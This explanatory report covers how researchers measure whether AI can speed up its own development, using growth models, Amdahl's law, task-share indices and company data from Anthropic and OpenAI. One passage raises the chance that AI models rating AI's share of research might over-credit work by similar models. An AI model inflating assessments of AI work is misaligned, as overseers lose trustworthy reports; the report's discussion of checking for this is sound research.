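# Measuring whether hardware and data limit AI's ability to speed up its own development

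## What is being measured, and the terms needed

Recursive improvement is the use of AI systems to help develop more capable AI systems. Companies that build the most advanced, or frontier, models already do this routinely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

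People disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development. Part of the work of building a model is thinking, coding and deciding, which AI systems can increasingly do. The rest is running chips, gathering data and using electricity. The accelerable share is the part of AI development that goes faster when research labour becomes more plentiful or better while chips and data stay fixed. The size of the speedup depends mostly on how large this share is and how it changes as research labour becomes cheap.

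### How a frontier model comes about

A new model starts from ideas, such as a different network design or a better way to train. Toner and colleagues divide the work that follows between two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas receive computing time. Research engineers write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. All of this work is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it.

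Testing the ideas takes computers as well as labour. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that, before the final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. The final run occupies a large cluster of chips for months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Extra researchers can do little to shorten a run once it has begun.

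AI labour can supply some kinds of data but not others. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he had used AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for training later models, and that he could have made far fewer by himself. But to get data on how a laboratory procedure or a factory process turns out, somebody has to carry it out and wait for the result.

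### Three uses of compute

Compute is the quantity of calculation that chips perform, and AI developers use it for three things during development. Training compute goes into the final training of a released model. Experiment compute goes into trial runs and tests that do not produce the released model. Research inference compute goes into running AI systems that do research work, such as a coding agent that writes and debugs an experiment. Answering customers' questions also uses compute but is not part of development.

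Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final runs behind released models. Denain and Wu put the share of this kind of spending that went to final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The shares of actual calculation would differ, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The OpenAI total is also based on investor documents from September 2024, which contained projections for the last quarter.

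Research inference is the least visible of the three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on its share of any company's research spending. The paper quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could still be small, because the starting level isn't given.

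Confusing these uses leads to wrong conclusions, such as that OpenAI's need for chips fell because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers it likely that GPT-5 took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

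Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement and doubles when the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The compute needed to train a model that matches its error in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly one halving every nine months. This example covers a small, old model and one kind of error, so it does not establish the rate for current frontier systems.

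Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company triples its chips and also finds methods that halve the compute needed for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Multiplying the two assumes that a better method helps equally at every size of training run, which is only roughly true.

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X, it is the slope of log Y against log X. If the rate of discovery has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, one percent more researchers bring half a percent more discoveries, and doubling the researchers multiplies discoveries by about 1.4 (two to the power 0.5). The elasticity describes conditions at one moment and can fall if the number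 of researchers grows while the number of chips does not.

### Scores for capability

Two measures of capability recur in this field. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Index points are not percentages. To use the index in calculations with elasticities, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the score, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. This definition is a convention, so a claim that capability has "doubled" means little without a stated scale.

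The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, however long the model takes. Toner and colleagues consider the measure unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts because its trend has been fairly regular. They also warn that current evaluations contain few "messy" tasks, which are common in research and have vague specifications, a lot of context or results that are hard to score.

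### The dispute, and what fast and slow mean

On one view, running many AI systems as researchers would greatly speed up AI progress even if no company bought another chip. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's description of the mechanism, which they call a software-only singularity. AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips find better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who find further improvements, and so on.

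The opposing view is that this loop is soon limited by inputs that thinking cannot supply. New ideas need to be tested in experiments, which require chips. Adding chips takes electricity and capital, and new skills may need data that nobody has collected. Progress would speed up for a while and then settle at the pace set by the scarcest input.

Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence for the other. When models had difficulty operating a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon replace. Similarly, a sceptic could attribute the growing share of tasks that AI can do to developers automating the easy tasks first. This is a good reason to argue about measured quantities, but a measurement helps only if both sides say in advance what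 result would change their minds.

"Fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" can be made measurable in at least two ways. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even the slow case would be far faster than the world economy has grown in modern times.

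The other way is to count years of progress per calendar year. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe a software intelligence explosion as several years of AI progress compressed into one through software advances alone. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, a 27-fold rise in one year would equal three ordinary years of progress. This measure addresses recursive improvement more directly, because a developer's research could accelerate long before the effect reached world output. It requires a stated baseline and a way to separate software gains from gains that came from buying more chips.

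### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives a first estimate of what faster labour is worth. If labour takes up a fraction p of the time from idea to result, and labour becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Consider a project that takes ten weeks, six of them labour and four of them waiting for machines. Labour that is ten times faster cuts the six weeks to 0.6. The project now takes 4.6 weeks, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even instantaneous labour would leave the four weeks of waiting, and the gain could never exceed 2.5 times.

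| Labour's share of the original time | Gain if labour is 10 times faster | Gain if labour is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

Increasing AI's working speed from ten times to a hundred times faster adds little to the overall gain when the labour share is 60%, but nearly doubles it when the share is 90%. An error in estimating the labour share can therefore matter more than a large error in estimating how fast AI works.

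As a first approximation, the calculation treats the four weeks of machine time as fixed. Researchers with cheap labour could reduce it by planning each trial more carefully, stopping failing runs earlier, or extracting more from existing results. Denain and Wu note that chips used for research sit idle between runs and during debugging, so some machine time is really labour time. If such changes halved the wait to two weeks, the project would take 2.6 weeks and would be about 3.8 times faster, well above the supposed limit. Economists use the term "elasticity of substitution" for how far labour can replace experiments in this way.

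The fraction can also move in the other direction. In Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Two weeks of such work would bring the project back up to 6.6 weeks and reduce the gain to 1.5 times. A time diary from before automation cannot show which of these adjustments will be larger.

### Good's argument

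The prediction of an intelligence explosion predates all of these measurements. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. His better-known 1965 article defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

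The philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than any human can design better machines than humans can. If humans designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. The next machine can do the same, which leads to a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

Even an endless sequence of improvements can be slow or level off. If the first machine is 10 points better than its predecessor on some scale, the next 5 points better and the next 2.5, with the gain halving each time, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good's conclusion therefore needs another premise about the size of each step. Chalmers supplied one, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether this is true of AI research is an empirical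 question.

Delays can also limit the speed-up. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of subjective work. Once AI systems do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If manufacturing the new chips adds six months to each step, no step can take less than six months, and speed never becomes infinite. It would still eventually double about twice a year, which is very fast. Cunningham and colleagues point out more generally that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input becomes a bottleneck.

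### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Writers have attached the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to claims of very different strength. A research note by METR distinguishes three usages:

- any feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, a usage that the note attributes to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others;
- feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the phrase;
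- fully autonomous development, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, the sense that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic adopted in June 2026.

One author may use more than one of them. Clark has also written of a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, which he contrasts with the "maximalist" version, full autonomy. The technical literature also uses terms inconsistently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answer to a system that conducts AI research.

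A company whose AI agents write most of its code meets the weakest definition but may meet neither of the others. Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration, because a lack of chips could still delay research done entirely by AI. Acceleration could also begin while people still do some of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase as a technical term for this reason. They use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not companies still employ people. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a far stricter sense than most writers intend. Self-sustaining acceleration falls between the two. It means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in chips, human researchers or other outside inputs, which requires feedback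 strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

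## Stating the condition that evidence has to test

A standard model of economic growth shows how strong the feedback from better AI must be to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and which quantities researchers need to measure.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain technological progress in the economy as a whole. Applied to AI, it relates algorithmic efficiency, A, to research effort, R:

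new improvements per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive research effort is. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate of efficiency rises when more researchers work at the same time. It is normally 1 or less, because they duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate by 1.74 instead of 2. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements as efficiency rises. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

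With constant research effort, growth therefore slows, and steady growth requires ever more effort. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), on a steady path the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R equals λ/β, the return to research. If the return is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency.

### Adding the loop

In the basic model, research effort comes from outside. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The current level of efficiency now affects new improvements by two routes. The direct route has an elasticity of 1 − β. The elasticity of the loop is the product of the elasticities at each step. Adding the two routes gives the total:

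total elasticity = (1 − β) + λ × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

Suppose β is 0.8 and λ is 0.7. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.3%. The direct route contributes 0.2 and the loop contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.42, for a total of 0.62.

The critical value is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new improvements divided by the existing level. If efficiency rises by 1% and the flow of improvements rises by only 0.62%, the growth rate falls. There are three regimes:

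- **Below 1:** the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress gradually fizzles out.
- **Exactly 1:** the growth rate stays constant, which gives ordinary exponential growth.
- **Above 1:** the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

The calculation holds chips, human researchers and other outside inputs fixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the value for the direct route alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and historical studies of software also find it below 1. Any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from the loop.

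### A toy example

Suppose AI systems on a fixed stock of chips supply all research labour, they do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and idea difficulty β is 1. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency multiplies the supply of AI labour by 2.46 (2 to the power 1.3), because better methods make models more capable as well as making them need less compute. After each doubling, 2.46 times as much labour works on ideas that are twice as hard to find, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 23%.

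If each doubling of efficiency multiplies AI labour by only 1.62 (2 to the power 0.7), the extra labour does not make up for the extra difficulty, and the growth rate falls by about 19%.

The exponents 1.3 and 0.7 are values of the loop's overall return, the number of times AI research labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The overall return equals the return to research if AI labour rises in exact proportion to efficiency. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next four go as follows.

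| Overall return | Change in growth rate per doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +23% | 6.0, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 |
| 1.0 | none | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 |
| 0.7 | −19% | 6.0, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 |

In general, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β(r − 1)), where r is the overall return and β is idea difficulty. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For a given r, a larger β makes either change faster.

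Taken literally, the first row implies infinitely many doublings within 32 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects this, since some limit would intervene first. He also shows that the infinity depends on the form of the equation. In the toy example, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount to the growth rate, progress would still accelerate forever and the total elasticity would always exceed 1, but efficiency would not become infinite in finite time.

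These equations also assume that an improvement starts helping with research immediately. Any fixed minimum time for a trip around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, keeps growth from becoming infinite in finite time, as the manufacturing delay does in Yudkowsky's example. An elasticity above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration, but it does not show how extreme it would become.

### The three-term form

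Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms, each of which researchers could in principle estimate separately. Subtracting the direct route from both sides and dividing by β gives:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

With the earlier numbers, the return to research is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and the product is 0.875 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.525. The response of research effort to capability would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.57 for acceleration to begin.

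The evidence for the return to research would be the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort over a period of steady progress. Research effort combines human researchers, experiment compute and research inference compute, with each input's growth weighted by its share of spending. The weights rest on the assumption that companies spend efficiently, in which case an input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

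Choosing how to measure research effort is difficult. Erdil and colleagues note that, for progress in chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count often grows much faster when a field is new, which lowers the estimated return. They also found that in many cases no measure of research effort significantly improved the model's fit to the data, so an estimated return can look more precise than the evidence justifies.

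To measure the **response of research effort to capability**, one would give a team a slightly more capable model, keep its staff and chips the same, and see how much more research it completes from start to finish. This response differs from uplift, which compares work with AI to work without it. A team could be four times as productive with AI as without it and still gain little from the next model, for example because it spends most of its time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider this term the hardest of the three to measure. They suggest randomised trials that vary how capable the AI is, or an indirect estimate from the share of research spending that goes to inference.

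The **response of capability to efficiency** is how much a model's score rises when developers use better methods with the same training compute. If algorithms and chips matter only through effective compute, better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, which researchers can estimate from existing models. Researchers can't rely on that estimate if new methods help mainly in larger training runs, because better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would then help less than past trends suggest.

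The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the result. If someone redefines capability so that every percentage change in it is twice as large, the third term doubles and the second halves. But both terms must use the same scale, so an estimate based on time horizons can't be multiplied directly by one based on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Why both cost and range have to improve

The three-term form treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Extra copies of a model do not help with a task the model cannot do at all.

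Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability, in this narrower sense, is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI produces on those tasks per unit of research inference compute. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1, so plenty of work on one only partly makes up for too little on another.

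*If only efficiency improves,* the remaining human tasks limit research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks at almost no cost. The human researchers move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human effort. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), output can rise at most tenfold, the same limit Amdahl's law gives for a labour share of 90%. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. These limits hold however cheap AI becomes, until it can do more of the tasks.

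*If only capability improves,* a shortage of AI labour limits research output. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and has enough chips for AI work equal to another 100. Its total research output can't exceed that of 200 researchers. In Tadepalli's model, the company reaches this maximum once AI can do half of the tasks. If AI learns to do the other half, output doesn't rise, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

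For progress to keep accelerating, both limits have to rise faster than ideas become harder to find. For each 1% improvement in AI technology, let η be the percentage rise in AI work per unit of compute, and let μ be the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do. The two requirements are:

- λη > β for efficiency
- λμ > (1 − σ)β for capability

In the long run, the slower kind of progress determines how fast research output grows. Until then, output's growth rate is roughly a weighted average of the two kinds' rates, and the weight gradually shifts to the slower one. A company could therefore measure a total elasticity above 1 for a while and still fail Tadepalli's condition later.

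Cunningham and colleagues can use an elasticity without knowing exactly how humans and AI systems combine, but the elasticity may change. Tadepalli makes a long-run prediction by assuming that η, μ and the other parameters stay constant, which recent data can't establish. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, so meeting both requirements would not rule out a shortage of chips for experiments.

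### Starting from full automation

An earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), assumes that AI can do every task in AI research and holds hardware fixed. No tasks then require humans, so only Tadepalli's efficiency requirement remains.

They illustrate the feedback with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes one AI researcher two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling requires six papers, it takes three months, and if the third requires eighteen, it takes four and a half. Progress slows because each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third takes just over a month. The dividing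 line between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to a return of 1.

A fizzle can still be fast at first, so a burst of rapid progress right after full automation would not show that the return exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. Their 35% is higher than the 23% implied by the toy example because they use a higher value of β.

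Eth and Davidson's result assumes full automation and that no other input limits progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. The return directly accounts only for the first. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote this paper, so its use of the same threshold is not independent support for their model.

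The analyses by Tadepalli and by Eth and Davidson suit different situations. Tadepalli's model can't describe full automation because it assumes that some tasks, however few, always remain human-only. Eth and Davidson's model can't show whether the current, partly automated process is on course to accelerate. If AI takes over the last human tasks soon, the capability requirement matters only briefly. If a few tasks stay human-only for years, it may matter more than the return.

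### Growth spurts

An acceleration can be real and still stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which this could happen.

In the first, AI speeds up work on one algorithm but not on another that the system also needs. Suppose that a training process has two stages, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and that AI helps improve only the second. If the second stage becomes ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the total is still 50.5. Overall efficiency can't quite double, however efficient the second stage becomes. Progress looks rapid at first and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the first stage as well.

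In the second, an algorithm approaches a ceiling. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already use 50% of the chip's theoretical capacity, further work can at most double their speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Software as a whole presumably has some limit on fixed hardware, and Eth and Davidson expect the return to fall to zero as AI approaches it. They see no particular reason to think the limit lies just above the level of the first systems to automate AI research.

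To tell a temporary acceleration from a lasting one, researchers would need to know which parts of development AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work whose results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, than in work whose results are expensive to check, such as choosing a new network design. If AI contributes mostly to the first kind of work while the second takes up a growing share of the remaining costs, the acceleration is probably temporary.

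### Narrow and broad capabilities

A lasting acceleration can also be confined to some abilities. The loop needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at medicine, management or manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms narrow and the other abilities broad, and only the narrow kind appears in their condition for accelerating efficiency. Broad capabilities would keep pace only if better algorithms continued to help them about as much as before.

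One reason the two might separate is that results are easier to check in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues point out that in mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. AI research partly fits this pattern, since agents can make a change, run a test and see whether performance improves. In biology, progress may depend more on real-world feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. A narrow acceleration would probably also do less for the separate loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips, because that revenue depends on what customers find useful.

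The boundary between narrow and broad capabilities is not sharp. Much of software development and mathematics is easy to check and has economic value in its own right. A system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly help in fields where data is scarce. Rising scores on coding and optimisation tasks are therefore evidence about the loop, but evidence about broad capabilities has to come from tasks whose results are slow or difficult to check.

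## Measuring the share of research work that AI can do

Tadepalli's capability requirement depends on how fast the share of research tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. To measure that share directly, researchers would list the tasks of AI research, weight each one by the staff time or money it takes, rate how much of it AI does, and check the ratings against independent evidence. The result is a share of research labour, which leaves out the time projects spend waiting for chips or data, so even 100% would not mean that all of AI development could speed up.

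### Code share and single-task gains

Companies more often publish simpler figures, such as the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Writing code is only one part of research, so writing 80% of the code doesn't mean that Claude did 80% of the research. Somebody still has to decide what the code should do and check the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. The figure is also the same whether a researcher specifies every function or makes a one-line request. Because AI makes code easier to produce, people can also ask for scripts that they would never have written by hand, which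 raises AI's share without replacing any existing work.

Measuring the amount of code has similar problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research. To estimate anything from the increase, Kwa has to assume that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025.

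Large gains on a single task are also a poor guide to the share of research work that AI can do. On one optimisation task, the improvement that Anthropic's models achieved rose from 3-fold to 52-fold. Suppose a program accounts for 5% of a developer's computing costs. Making it 3 times faster saves 3.3% of the total, and making it 52 times faster saves 4.9%, only 1.6 percentage points more. A computer can also check the result of such a task within minutes or hours, which isn't true of much research.

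### Listing the tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each. Its entries are too broad to measure the share of research work that AI can do. One task it lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost everything an AI researcher does.

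Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks for AI companies, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. The "run" category, for example, includes monitoring runs in progress, keeping the hardware working and keeping the service reliable for users.

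The task list has to separate work that AI will take over at different times. For example, if AI could watch a training run but not manage the cluster, a single rating for "running experiments" would not describe either job correctly. Epoch AI therefore split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It divided tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, especially finely because people disagree about how well AI can do them. It did not sort tasks by stage of training, because work such as writing experiment code would appear several times.

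The list came from published literature and brainstorming, not from observing researchers at work, and Epoch AI expects to have missed some tasks. The list also describes how people do research today, and AI systems may not need to do some of these tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues. New human tasks may also keep appearing, as Toner and colleagues' "expanding pie" model predicts. If the list stays fixed, the measured share could approach 100% while people remain busy with unlisted tasks.

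### Choosing the weights

Counting tasks equally would give a weekly status update as much weight as writing all the code for an experiment. Staff time is a better weight, but the resulting share depends on when it is measured.

Suppose a team spends 60 of every 100 hours on engineering and 40 on choosing and interpreting experiments. AI then takes the lead in all the engineering, so the staff spend 10 hours supervising it and the other 90 choosing and interpreting experiments. AI leads 60% of the work if tasks are weighted by the original hours but only 10% if they are weighted by the new hours, even though the AI is the same in both calculations.

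Including the hours that AI systems work gives another answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. By that count, agents account for 76% of all hours. But an agent may do far more in an hour than a person, or spend the hour on a failed attempt.

The most suitable weights for Tadepalli's model are the hours that a human expert would need for each task, though these become harder to observe as people stop doing the work by hand. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, dismissed the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Weighting tasks by expert hours doesn't fully answer this objection, because an experiment that nobody would have bothered to run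 without AI has no natural weight in the original workload.

Staff time also understates the importance of decisions that take little time but commit a lot of resources. A few people might spend an afternoon choosing a training run that then occupies a cluster for months. Weighting tasks by the cost of the chips they commit would make that afternoon count for more, but the measure would then combine the share of research labour with the amount of compute a project needs.

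### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic, is the most complete published attempt to follow this procedure. According to Tadepalli, they divided the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The ratings used Epoch AI's six-level scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company worked from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

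| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work at this level or above, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | 100% |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups | not published |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it | not published |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close human direction | over 90% |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, under supervision | 26% |
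| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | none |

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% six months later. The share of research that AI can do could be over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which level counts. Tadepalli's model doesn't account for supervision, because it divides tasks into those AI can do and those only humans can do. A task at AL4 falls between the two, because a person still corrects the course of the work and approves the result.

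The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret. A category adds nothing to the 26% until its rating reaches AL4, and then it adds its full weight. A small improvement across many categories just below AL4 could therefore raise the figure sharply. In August roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3, so another sharp rise would not need a large advance in AI. Progress could also stall if the remaining categories need a kind of judgement that Claude lacks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the hardest categories will follow the same trend as the easiest ones.

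Using AI to rate AI's work adds further uncertainty. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. A model could give too much credit to work done by similar models. People could check for this by rating a random sample of categories without seeing the models' answers. If different models rated different months, part of the change could also come from the raters, which could be tested by having one rater score the records from both February and August. Outsiders can't run either test because Anthropic published only the overall shares, not the tasks or their ratings.

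Employee surveys can be weak evidence of how much research work AI can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic had based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

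METR has since had much closer access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data, including documents on autonomous research contributions, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says it was told that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. That agrees with the index, which puts most of the work at AL3 and none at AL5. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

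The assessment is only a partial check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but, unlike Anthropic, thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

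### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By contrast, the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

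The definition of an intern doesn't specify a success rate or the share of tasks that the system must be able to do. It also assumes that the task is already well defined, but much of the "decide" and "design" work in Epoch AI's list consists of turning vague problems into well-defined tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

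OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed at real tasks from its researchers are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. However, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Those successes can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons, which are based on models working alone.

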